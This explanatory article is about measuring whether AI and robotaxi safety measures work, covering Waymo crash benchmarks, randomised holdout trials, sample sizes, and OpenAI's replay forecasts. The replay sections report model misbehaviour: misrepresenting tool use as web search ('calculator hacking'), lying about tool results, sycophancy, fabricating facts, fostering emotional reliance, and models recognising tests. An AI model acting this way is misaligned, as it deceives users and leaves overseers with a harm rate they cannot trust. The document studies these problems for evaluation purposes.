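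The overall benchmark should have risen because a smaller share of miles was in Phoenix. Weighting Waymo's December human rates by the June mix of cities, and using June's rate for Atlanta, gives about 4.0. Instead, the benchmark fell to 3.77, mostly because the estimated human rate for San Francisco dropped from 7.47 to 6.71. Waymo may have expanded into quieter parts of the Bay Area, which would lower the human rate for its routes, or used newer human data.

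Waymo's own cumulative rate also fell, which implies about 0.6 injury crashes per million miles on the miles added between the two editions. Chance could easily explain a change of this size, since there were only about 60 crashes on the newer miles. The reduction relative to human drivers stayed at 82%, so the lower rate is not clear evidence of better software.

### Peer review and a separate analysis

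Waymo's researchers have published versions of this comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025. They matched the human benchmarks to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations, and sorted crashes into 11 types. Waymo's overall rates of injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes were significantly lower. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (confidence interval 87% to 99%) and airbag crashes were 91% lower (76% to 98%). No type of crash was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

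Peer review can catch errors in the method, but Waymo employees designed the benchmark and the company supplied the mileage. IIHS published a separate analysis in July 2026, covering crashes from 2021 to 2024. Waymo accounts for unreported crashes by adding them to the human side. The IIHS researchers instead removed crashes from the driverless side if a person probably wouldn't have reported them to the police, such as when someone complained of pain but left the scene. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes, across all companies, that happened on public roads with the automation engaged.

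Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The result for all reportable crashes varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

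The researchers had to judge which crashes a person would report, but errors in those judgments are unlikely to reverse the overall result, because at the human rate Waymo would have had about 200 reportable crashes instead of 64. The IIHS analysis used Waymo's crash reports and mileage, so it is not fully independent evidence. However, the IIHS has no stake in the company, and it also found a large reduction using a different correction.

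IIHS could not do the same for other robotaxi companies because they don't publish their driverless miles. Researchers can still compare the types of crashes these companies have, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports to NHTSA. If intersection crashes are a smaller share of a company's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, its cars may be relatively good at intersections. But shares can't show whether the cars crash less often overall, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same shares.

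### Which drivers and which trips Waymo replaces

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That suits a comparison with current traffic, but a city that could reduce drunk driving by other means might prefer to compare Waymo with sober drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. There is some evidence on how Waymo compares with newer cars, which have better safety features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports the results of a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles. Waymo's injury claims were 92% lower than those for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than those for the latest generation of human-driven cars.

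A larger uncertainty is how much human driving Waymo replaces. The formula for crashes avoided assumes that without Waymo, people would have driven all of those 271.3 million miles. Some passengers would have taken a bus or stayed home, and robotaxis also drive empty between passengers, which private cars rarely do. If only half of Waymo's miles replaced human driving at average risk, the estimate would fall from 841 injury crashes avoided to about 330.

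At its current crash rate, Waymo's service reduces injury crashes as long as more than about 18% of its miles replace miles that people would have driven. That seems very likely, so Waymo is probably reducing crashes, but the number avoided is much less certain. Waymo argues that its service could increase crashes overall only if it raised total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. That threshold is wrong because if Waymo's trips replaced no human driving, all 182 of its injury crashes would be additional, even if total driving rose by only 1%.

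### Simulating what another driver would have done

Waymo doesn't yet compare fatal crashes directly because they are so rare. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Scanlon and colleagues, which would mean only about three deaths over a distance equal to Waymo's entire mileage. Before it had a large fleet, the company instead reconstructed real crashes and simulated its own software in them.

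Researchers work out how the vehicles in a past crash moved, then replace one of the drivers with the simulated software and rerun the crash to see whether the vehicles still collide. Waymo did this with fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in a study published in 2021. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the dangerous situation, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result is unsurprising, since many of the drivers it replaced were presumably speeding, driving drunk or ignoring a signal, and the software is designed not to do those things. The 82% figure is more informative because the software had to respond to someone else's mistake.

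Simulation lets researchers change the driver and keep everything else the same. But people in the scene might have reacted differently to a different car, and researchers have to guess how. The sample also includes only crashes that human drivers had, so it leaves out situations that people handle easily and the software handles badly.

Companies can apply the same idea to their own crashes. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Waymo compared its car with a person "in this same situation", which seems to leave out whether a careful driver would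 have approached the school more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how the cars behave around schools, including whether they keep to the speed limit.

### Did the school-bus fix work?

All of these estimates compare Waymo's whole system with human drivers. A company that wants to know whether one software update improved safety needs to compare its cars with its own cars without that update. Suppose human advisers gave harmful responses in 100 of every 100,000 conversations similar to those of the invented assistant. The assistant, with its rate of 20, would have avoided 240,000 harmful responses in the second quarter. The new model without the measure would have had a rate of 30 and avoided 210,000, so the measure accounts for only 30,000.

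Waymo's dashboard also pools every software release since the service began. If a bad update doubled the rate of injury crashes over the latest 10 million miles, the cumulative rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69. Scanlon and colleagues discuss measuring each version separately, but note that a version may never accumulate enough miles and that it is hard to decide how large a change counts as a new version. At Waymo's current injury crash rate, researchers would need more than 500 million miles under each of two versions for a good chance of detecting a 20% reduction. 500 million miles is about twice the total distance Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver.

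Waymo's driverless cars sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then drove on too early, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* dates the fault to a software release on 20 August 2025 and the fix to a release on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo told NHTSA it had finished updating the affected cars by 17 November.

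In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix for the school bus violations was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the work was complete. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

The fix may have worked even though most of the violations came after it. The faulty software was on the road for about three months, and nearly a year has passed since the fix, though NHTSA's count may not cover all of that time. Use also grew, with Waymo's cumulative mileage in Austin, where many of the violations took place, rising from 10.7 million to 21.1 million miles in the first half of 2026. Even if the update had halved the rate of violations, more of them could have occurred after it than before.

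Outsiders can't calculate the incident rate because NHTSA has not published its total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. Miles driven would also be a poor measure of exposure, since cars encounter almost no school buses at midnight or during the summer holidays. Waymo has said that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), but a useful estimate would need exact numbers for each software version.

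The Austin school district's records allow a rough comparison of violations before and after Waymo's software fix. By early December the district's bus cameras had recorded 19 violations that school year, and the district said five had happened in November after software updates. Blad gives a total of 23 by late January. If the 19 include those five, there were 14 violations in roughly eleven weeks before the fix and nine in the twelve weeks after it. A drop from 14 to 9 could easily be chance, or regression to the mean, since Waymo made the fix after a run of violations. School holidays would also have reduced the later count, while growth in Waymo's service would have increased it. Some of the five November violations may have involved cars still running the old software.

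When new violations emerged after the recall, a Waymo spokesperson said its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. That figure is irrelevant to whether the update worked. Waymo said in January 2026 that none of the school-bus incidents had involved a collision, so neither the failure nor the fix would have changed the crash rates on its dashboard. The spokesperson also claimed a "material improvement" since the update, which is relevant, but gave no numbers.

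Waymo may have better evidence in its own records. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, some of its cars probably had the corrected software while others did not yet have it. The company could compare the two groups' violations per stopped school bus. However, with so few violations, twelve days would probably be too short to tell a modest improvement from none.

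## Running systems with and without the measure side by side

Past records and outside benchmarks are indirect ways to estimate what would have happened without the safety measure. A company can get a closer estimate by running its system with the measure for some users and without it for others during the same weeks.

*Causal Software Engineering* (Pietrantuono, Giamattei and colleagues, 2026) describes a software team that credits a change in its program with cutting delays, although another service gained capacity in the same hour. When the team repeats the change without the extra capacity, the delays return. The team could have avoided the mistake by sending only part of its traffic to the new version and comparing it with the old one.

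When groups with and without the measure run during the same weeks, growth and calendar time can't explain a difference between them. If the invented assistant's conversations triple, they triple in both groups, and a holiday or an alarming news story affects both. Growth may still change how well the measure works, so the result applies to the scale and mix of uses at the time of the trial.

### Splitting by user, customer or hour

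The simplest design assigns users at random. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) describes how the Chinese social platform RedNote does this for its AI search. A formula turns each user's ID into a group number, so a user stays in the same group as long as the ID stays the same. Each version gets 10% of live traffic, and all versions run over the same period.

Assigning each user to one version works better than assigning each conversation, because someone who gets a refusal can open a new conversation and land on the version without the measure. Users' follow-up messages can also affect how often the system fails. In *SAFE-Teen* (2026), which tested 18 chatbots in simulated conversations with teenagers, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the teenager pushed back and the chatbot had no teen-safety prompt.

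Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but the measure can then change how much each group uses the assistant. The company should therefore report harm per assigned user as well as per conversation, and include people who stopped using the assistant. This still leaves out some of the extra use the measure causes, because people who sign up for the assistant's reputation for safety will land in both groups.

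A trial lasting a week or two also misses slow effects, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. To catch those, a company can keep a small group of users, called a holdout, on the old version for months. But if the holdout also misses three later model updates, the comparison gives the combined effect of the updates and the safety measure.

Companies that serve many businesses can instead release the measure to customers in stages, in random order so that the riskiest customers don't all go first. Analysts then have to compare customers with and without the measure in the same week, because most of the data with the measure comes from late in the rollout, when use is higher and the mix of uses may have changed. This comparison is no longer possible once every customer has the measure.

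Another option is to switch the measure on and off for everyone, in blocks of a few hours or a day. The company should choose at random which blocks have the measure on, because people who use a chatbot at 3 a.m. may differ a lot from those who use it at noon. It also needs many blocks, or one unusual day could decide the result. The main weakness is that effects can outlast a block. Someone refused at 11:50 may try again at 12:10, when the measure is off, which makes the measure look better than it is.

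### When one group affects the other

This comparison assumes that one group's version doesn't affect the other group. Suppose a user of the unprotected version gets instructions for a dangerous online challenge and posts them in a group chat. Protected users can follow them too, so a trial that counts injuries will understate the measure's effect. A trial that counts only harmful responses won't measure this spread.

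Attackers cause the opposite error. Suppose the hypothetical new model gives 30 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations without the measure. Of these, 10 go to deliberate attackers, and the measure blocks exactly those 10. The blocked attackers open new accounts until they get one without the measure, then make as many successful requests as before.

| Share of conversations with the measure (invented) | Rate with the measure | Rate without it | Apparent effect | Overall rate |
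|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 30.1 | 10.1 | 30 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 99% | 20 | 1,020 | 1,000 | 30 |
| 100% | 20 | none left | none | 20 |

At every partial release, the measure prevents nothing, because the attackers only move to unprotected accounts. The 99% release makes the measure look far more effective than it is, because all the attackers end up in the last unprotected 1%. The 1% trial comes very close to the true effect of a full release, which is 10, but only if the attackers give up once no unprotected accounts are left. The trial overstates the effect if they instead find a way around the measure, which they have little reason to look for while 99% of accounts are unprotected.

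Small trials can also overestimate the effect of any measure that relies on staff, because reviewers who can read every flagged conversation during a 1% trial may fall far behind after a full release.

A company can reduce interference by assigning whole schools, businesses or countries to one version, so that people who talk to each other mostly have the same one. It can also test for interference by protecting 10% of users in some regions and 90% in others. If unprotected users receive more harmful responses in the regions with 90% protection, attackers are probably moving between groups. Both approaches leave fewer independent units to compare, so the estimates are less precise.

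### How many conversations a trial needs

Suppose the invented company wants to tell a rate of 30 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations from a rate of 20. With p₀ for the rate without the measure and p₁ for the rate with it, the number of conversations needed in each group is approximately:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²**

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, which is a 5% chance of finding an effect if the measure does nothing. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The answer is about 392,000 conversations per group. The company should expect about 118 harmful responses in the group without the measure and 78 in the group with it.

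An assistant with 300 million conversations a quarter would collect enough data in less than six hours, though such a short trial would miss differences between days of the week. A product with 10,000 conversations a day would need eleven weeks. Small field studies have to measure something more common than harm. *Safety Nudges*, for example, looked at awareness of risk among 45 chatbot users. Each user would have needed to hold about 17,000 conversations for the study to detect this difference in harm.

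The formula treats every conversation as independent, but one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. If each user has m conversations, and the outcomes of any two of them have correlation ρ, the required n grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 10 conversations per user and a ρ of 0.05, the trial needs 569,000 conversations per group.

An imperfect grader increases the required sample size further. The grader described earlier, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.99%, would turn rates of 30 and 20 into observed rates of 34 and 26. The smaller difference and the noise from false alarms raise the requirement from 392,000 to about 736,000, even before allowing for repeated use.

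The groups can be different sizes. If nearly everyone has the measure, the protected group's rate is known almost exactly, and a holdout of about 235,000 conversations is enough. That is less than 0.1% of the invented assistant's conversations in the quarter.

### What live trials have measured

Companies regularly run randomised trials on live users, but the published ones mostly measure whether people like the product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's trials of AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta typically gave 10% of traffic to the new model and 10% to the current one, and compared the groups over seven days. The main outcomes were how regularly and how much people used the characters. Seven of the eight models Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. Meta checked safety with classifiers and adversarial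 testing before release.

The second outcome, which Meta calls engagement depth, averages only over users who engaged at all during the week. A model that drove away casual users would raise this average even if nobody used the characters more. A harm rate among people who keep using a chatbot has the same weakness, because a safety measure that drives away the people most at risk will seem to have protected them.

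Live trials can still reveal problems that other tests miss. Meta's reward model, which predicts which responses people will prefer, scored version 12 higher than its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, but engagement depth fell by 2.9% in the live trial. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited the reward model's mistakes.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a live trial that failed to catch a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people excessively. It had first tried the update on a small number of users, looking at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results looked good, and OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Random assignment had presumably worked, but the trial didn't measure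 sycophancy, and people may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that flatters them.

No company seems to have published a trial from 2025 or 2026 in which it randomly withheld a safeguard from ordinary users and counted the resulting harm. The closest example is a school experiment with an older model, published in a journal in 2025. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two GPT-4 maths tutors on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. One tutor worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had safeguards, including input from teachers and instructions to give hints instead of answers. A third group of students had only textbooks and notes.

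*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that during practice, students with the ordinary version of an AI tutor did 48% better than those without AI, and students with the guarded version did 127% better. After the researchers took the tools away, students who had used the ordinary version did 17% worse than those who had never had AI. The safeguards largely prevented this loss. A trial that stopped at the practice sessions would have missed the harm. Without the group that had no AI, the trial could have shown that one version was better than the other, but not that the ordinary version left students worse off than having no AI tutor.

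### Separating the measure from the new model

The invented company introduced its measure and its new model on the same day. If it ran a trial of the old assistant against the new, protected one, the rate would fall from 25 to 20 on the second quarter's use mix. That difference of 5 combines the effects of the new model and the measure. To separate them, the company needs a two-by-two comparison, in which it randomly assigns users to the old or new model, with or without the measure.

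| Harmful responses per 100,000 conversations (invented, second quarter's use mix) | Without the measure | With the measure | Effect of the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 25 | 19 | −6 |
| New model | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Effect of the new model | +5 | +1 | |

The measure prevents 6 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations on the old model and 10 on the new one. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the measure's effect depends on the model. Extrapolating from a trial on the old model would give 18,000 harmful responses prevented over 300 million conversations, but the measure prevents 30,000 on the new model. Applying the old model's 24% reduction to the new model's rate would also give too low a figure, 21,600.

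The interaction is hard to measure precisely. To detect the difference between 6 and 10 with the usual power, the company would need about 4.6 million conversations in each of the four groups, nearly twelve times as many as it needs to detect the measure's effect on the new model alone. Bundling more changes into a release makes this harder, because four changes produce 16 combinations. That is one reason nobody can divide the credit for OpenAI's October 2025 mental-health update among its parts. OpenAI's April 2025 update may be a real example of an interaction. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic when combined.

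Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,510 paid participants make choices such as how to invest money or whether to share it. Before most choices, participants talked with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, which had either an ordinary prompt or a more sycophantic one that encouraged it to make them feel confident in the way they were leaning. Each of the four combinations of model and prompt had about 2,500 conversations. Compared with no chat, the ordinary prompt brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic prompt had almost no effect.

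These estimates pool the two models. Pooling is efficient when a prompt has a similar effect on both, since every conversation then helps to estimate that effect. When the effects differ, the average may be wrong for both models. For the invented measure, pooling equal-sized groups would give an effect of 8, which is too high for the old model and too low for the new one.

A safety measure can appear more effective than it is if the model changes at the same time. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) compared OpenAI's older training, which taught models to refuse dangerous requests, with newer training, which taught them to help as much as they safely could. When two versions of a smaller model differed only in this training, human reviewers rated 33% fewer responses as clearly unsafe from the version with the newer training. The drop was 50% between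 two released models, o3 with the older training and GPT-5 with the newer.

Crediting the new training with the whole 50% would be wrong. Crediting it with 33% and GPT-5's other improvements with the rest would be almost as wrong, because the training may work better on a stronger model, as Yuan and colleagues suggest. Finding out would require a version of GPT-5 with the old refusal training, which they did not test. They also compared the models' answers to past ChatGPT prompts and did not try the variants on live users, so the results don't show how people would have reacted.

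### Why the credit depends on the order

The two-by-two comparison also helps to explain the invented assistant's fall from 40 harmful responses per 100,000 conversations to 20. The change in use mix lowers the old assistant's rate from 40 to 25. The new model then raises it to 30, and the measure lowers it to 20. In this order, the mix gets credit for 15 of the fall, the measure gets 10, and the model adds 5. (The earlier figure of 12.5 for the mix came from averaging over both quarters' harm rates.)

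Nothing in the data favors this order. If the company accounts for the measure before the new model, the rate goes from 40 to 25, then to 19, then to 20, and the company credits the measure with a reduction of only 6. To account for the change in mix later, the company also needs to know how each version would have performed on the first quarter's mix. Suppose ordinary conversations have a rate of 10 in every version. On the first quarter's mix, which had twice the share of sensitive conversations, the old model would then have a rate of 28 with the measure, and the new model would have a rate of 50 without it and 30 with it.

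| Order of the steps (invented) | Mix | New model | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, model, measure | −15 | +5 | −10 |
| Mix, measure, model | −15 | +1 | −6 |
| Model, mix, measure | −20 | +10 | −10 |
| Model, measure, mix | −10 | +10 | −20 |
| Measure, mix, model | −9 | +1 | −12 |
| Measure, model, mix | −10 | +2 | −12 |

Every row adds up to a fall of 20, but the measure's share ranges from 6 to 20. A press office could report only the fourth row and truthfully say that each step follows from the company's data. The measure's average share across all six orders, known in game theory as its Shapley value, is about 11.7. This average doesn't predict what would happen if the company removed the measure, though it may be a fair way to divide a bonus between teams.

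The decision being made is a better guide. A company deciding whether to keep the measure on its new model, with its current users, needs the difference between 30 and 20. The order matters only when someone wants to divide the whole change since last quarter among its causes, and no trial can establish a single correct way to do that.

### Withholding a safeguard

Every trial with an unprotected group leaves some people without a safeguard that might have helped them. Medical researchers usually justify this by their uncertainty about whether a treatment works, and there is often real uncertainty about AI safeguards too. For example, New York requires companion chatbots to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. Researchers writing for MSUToday (2026), Michigan State University's news site, urged caution about such reminders because the research evidence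 for them isn't strong.

Plausible measures can also turn out not to work. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) used chatbots to talk with people who had posted toxic comments online. Many engaged in good faith, and a sizable minority reflected on their behaviour or said they were willing to change. But the study found no change in behaviour compared with a control group. Expert opinion can't replace a trial. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers before they saw the results, and 82% expected a sycophantic chatbot to push people's choices further apart, but it brought them closer together.

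The number of people exposed to additional harm can be small. A holdout of 235,000 conversations with the invented assistant would produce about 24 more harmful responses than the same conversations would with the measure. If the trial persuaded the company to keep a measure it would otherwise have dropped, the trial would avert 30,000 harmful responses in a quarter. This argument for withholding the measure is reasonable when the harm is bad tax advice. It is much weaker if each harmful response encourages someone to kill themselves, and it fails if the company already has good evidence that the measure works.

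Serious harms also pose a practical problem. A company that grades conversations as they happen will find people in the unprotected group who need help, and it can hardly ignore them, but if it steps in, the group is no longer unprotected. Waiting until the trial is over to grade the conversations means choosing not to know who needs help while it runs.

Researchers often avoid the problem by studying milder cases. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a randomised trial with 2,302 UK residents, studied a single structured conversation with GPT-4o and left out crisis use, partly for ethical and safety reasons. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine Google DeepMind experiments on manipulation by AI, with 10,101 participants and oversight from an ethics committee chaired by independent academics. Recruiting participants makes oversight easier,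 but a study that leaves out people in crisis can't show how well a safeguard protects them.

Randomising the order of release is easier to defend. If a company can't give every customer the measure on the same day, drawing lots decides only who waits, and the average wait is the same as under any other order. Randomising is harder to defend if the company slows the rollout to get more data. Once a law such as New York's applies to every platform, it rules out this design within the state.

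Comparing two safeguards leaves nobody unprotected, but it shows only which one is better. The trial can give the same result whether both prevent a lot of harm or neither prevents any. It also needs far more data than comparing a safeguard with none, because the difference between two reasonable safeguards is usually smaller. To tell a rate of 20 from a rate of 22, the invented company would need about 8.2 million conversations per group instead of 392,000.

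## Replaying real conversations through a new model

In a replay, the company takes the openings of real past conversations, has the new model write the next response to each one, and counts the harmful responses. Users never see the responses, so the company can run the test before it is willing to give them the new system. Replay also doesn't require any users to go without the safety measure, as a live trial does. OpenAI calls this method deployment simulation, and in June and July 2026 it published a large test of how well the method predicts behaviour after release.

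### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The company draws a random sample of recent conversations with its current model and removes identifying details. OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models.
2. It deletes the last response in each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. Everything earlier stays fixed, including what the old model said.
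3. A grader, itself a language model, labels each new response against a list of undesired behaviours. A separate automated audit looks for problems that aren't on the list.
4. The share of responses with each label becomes the forecast, which the company freezes by registering it publicly.
5. After release, the company grades a random sample of real responses and compares the rates.

A random sample of real conversations shows how often a model fails in ordinary use, measured in harmful responses per 100,000. The hard tests in OpenAI's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models) don't show this rate.

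Replay also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with nearly all conversations from traditional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured harm rate will be too low, and so will estimates of how much harm a filter could prevent.

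### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It registered forecasts of 20 undesired behaviours for GPT-5.4 and worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted for the three earlier releases. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

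A company often needs to know only whether a problem will get better or worse. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the right direction in 84% of cases. For the 13 changes where OpenAI could compare replay with the hard tests, replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92%) and the hard tests for 7 (54%).

The gap is partly due to ties. In three of the hard tests' six misses, neither model had failed a single extremism prompt, so the test couldn't show a change in either direction. Replay got five changes right that the hard tests missed, and it missed none that the hard tests got right. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would happen by chance about 1 time in 16. This is encouraging evidence for replay, but 13 changes are too few to establish how much better it is.

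It is harder to beat the guess that the new model will behave exactly like the old one.

| Undesired responses per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
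| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast was closer than the old rate in the first four rows and further away in the last four. It was closer for 11 of all 20 behaviours. The results did not support OpenAI's registered claim that replay would do better than the old rates on average (p = 0.66).

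The average depends heavily on a few behaviours. OpenAI scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures that occurred, which gives common behaviours the most influence. Replay scored much better than the other method on lying about tools and worse by about as much on fabricated facts. It would have come out ahead overall if fabricated facts were excluded, and far behind if lying about tools were excluded. So 20 behaviours in one release can't show which method is better.

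OpenAI also reports that, among behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay estimated the new rates much better than a guess that the old rates would hold. The comparison favours replay, because a guess of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours selected because they changed, and nobody knows before a release which behaviours those will be.

The registration shows why freezing forecasts is useful. OpenAI registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4. It then made the replay more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The researchers later found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the old-rate guess look much worse than it was. Because the numbers were on record, they had to correct the error,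 even though this made their own method compare less favorably with that guess.

OpenAI registered a second claim, that replay would beat rates estimated from the hard tests. The final result favoured replay (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat this as confirmation because they had corrected another mistake after seeing the outcomes. With the forecasts made before the release, the p-value was 0.13.

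The audit for unlisted problems was tested on one real case, calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 introduced. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. OpenAI found that the audit would have caught this before release, but the behaviour was fairly common, so the result is little evidence of whether the audit would catch subtler failures. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were also furthest off for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate.

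### Test environment and changed conversations

A forecast can fail because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, or because people start having different conversations. To separate the two, the company also replays the new model on conversations from after its release:

**real rate / forecast = (real rate / replay on new conversations) × (replay on new conversations / replay on old conversations)**

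The first factor is the error from the test environment, because a perfect replay of a model's own conversations would reproduce its real rate. The second is the error from the change in conversations.

In the invented example, the new model with the safety measure gives 30 harmful responses per 100,000 on the first quarter's conversations and 20 on the second quarter's, which include fewer sensitive ones. A perfect replay of the first quarter's conversations would forecast 30, which is 1.5 times the second quarter's actual rate, only because the mix of uses changed. If the replay also lacked some of the real system's tools and found only 80% of failures, it would forecast 24, which is closer to 20 even though the replay is worse. A company that checked only the final error would overrate its test environment.

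OpenAI found that the test environment caused more of the error than changes in users' conversations did, especially in the worst misses. Its researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated the replayed responses with different software from what serves real users, a problem they say they have since fixed. Error from the test environment is preferable because a company can improve its own software but can't control what people ask.

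Rates also drift while the model stays the same. OpenAI tracked them weekly and found that, for the median behaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next. For the behaviours that varied most, the changes between models were larger. So a big jump at a release is probably partly due to the new model, while a change of ordinary size could easily have happened without one. This is a serious problem for the before-and-after methods described earlier. OpenAI's results suggest that replaying only the old model's most recent conversations reduces the error from drift.

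### Replaying agents that use tools

Agent tasks are harder to replay than chats. One coding task can involve hundreds of calls to tools that read files, run programs or contact other services, and the state of those services will have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the company is trying to predict.

OpenAI had another language model simulate the tools. The simulating model could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. OpenAI tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks by its employees. A judge model saw the real and replayed continuations of a task side by side and had to pick the real one. It mistakenly picked the replay 11.6% of the time when the simulating model lacked the extra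 information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would be wrong 50% of the time.

A replay could look realistic enough to fool a judge and still give an inaccurate harm rate, because it could leave out the rare tool failure that provokes bad behaviour. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own coding tasks, the rates of misaligned behaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones, which is more reassuring than fooling a judge.

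### What happened to emotional reliance

Responses that encouraged unhealthy dependence on the chatbot rose from 12.6 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. A little over four months before GPT-5.4's release, OpenAI had announced a cut of about 80% in such undesired responses. If GPT-5.2 had kept that whole reduction, a rise of this size would have brought the rate back to about half its original level. However, the two results don't form a single series, because the announcement concerned ChatGPT's default model, the replay study concerned the Thinking models, and OpenAI didn't publish the starting rate for the 80% cut.

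The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. In a sample of about 200,000 conversations, a rate of 12.6 per 100,000 means about 25 such responses, and GPT-5.4's rate would mean about 64. But the rise could come from the model, the conversations, or a grader that judged the two models' responses differently.

In the replay of conversations from GPT-5.2's time in service, GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 responses, slightly less often than GPT-5.2 had. If the replay was accurate, GPT-5.4 was no worse in the same situations, and the increase came from new ones. If the replay missed something about real use, as it did for calculator hacking, GPT-5.4 itself may have been worse.

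Replaying conversations from after GPT-5.4's release through both models would help settle this. If both had rates near 32, that would mean the conversations had changed. If GPT-5.2 stayed near 13 while GPT-5.4 reached 32, that would mean the new model had lost some of the earlier gain.

Even the first result wouldn't fully rule out GPT-5.4 as a cause, because those conversations contain its own earlier responses. If a model encourages dependence in its third response, the user's next message is more likely to invite more of it. The model therefore partly creates the openings, so holding them fixed removes some of its effect.

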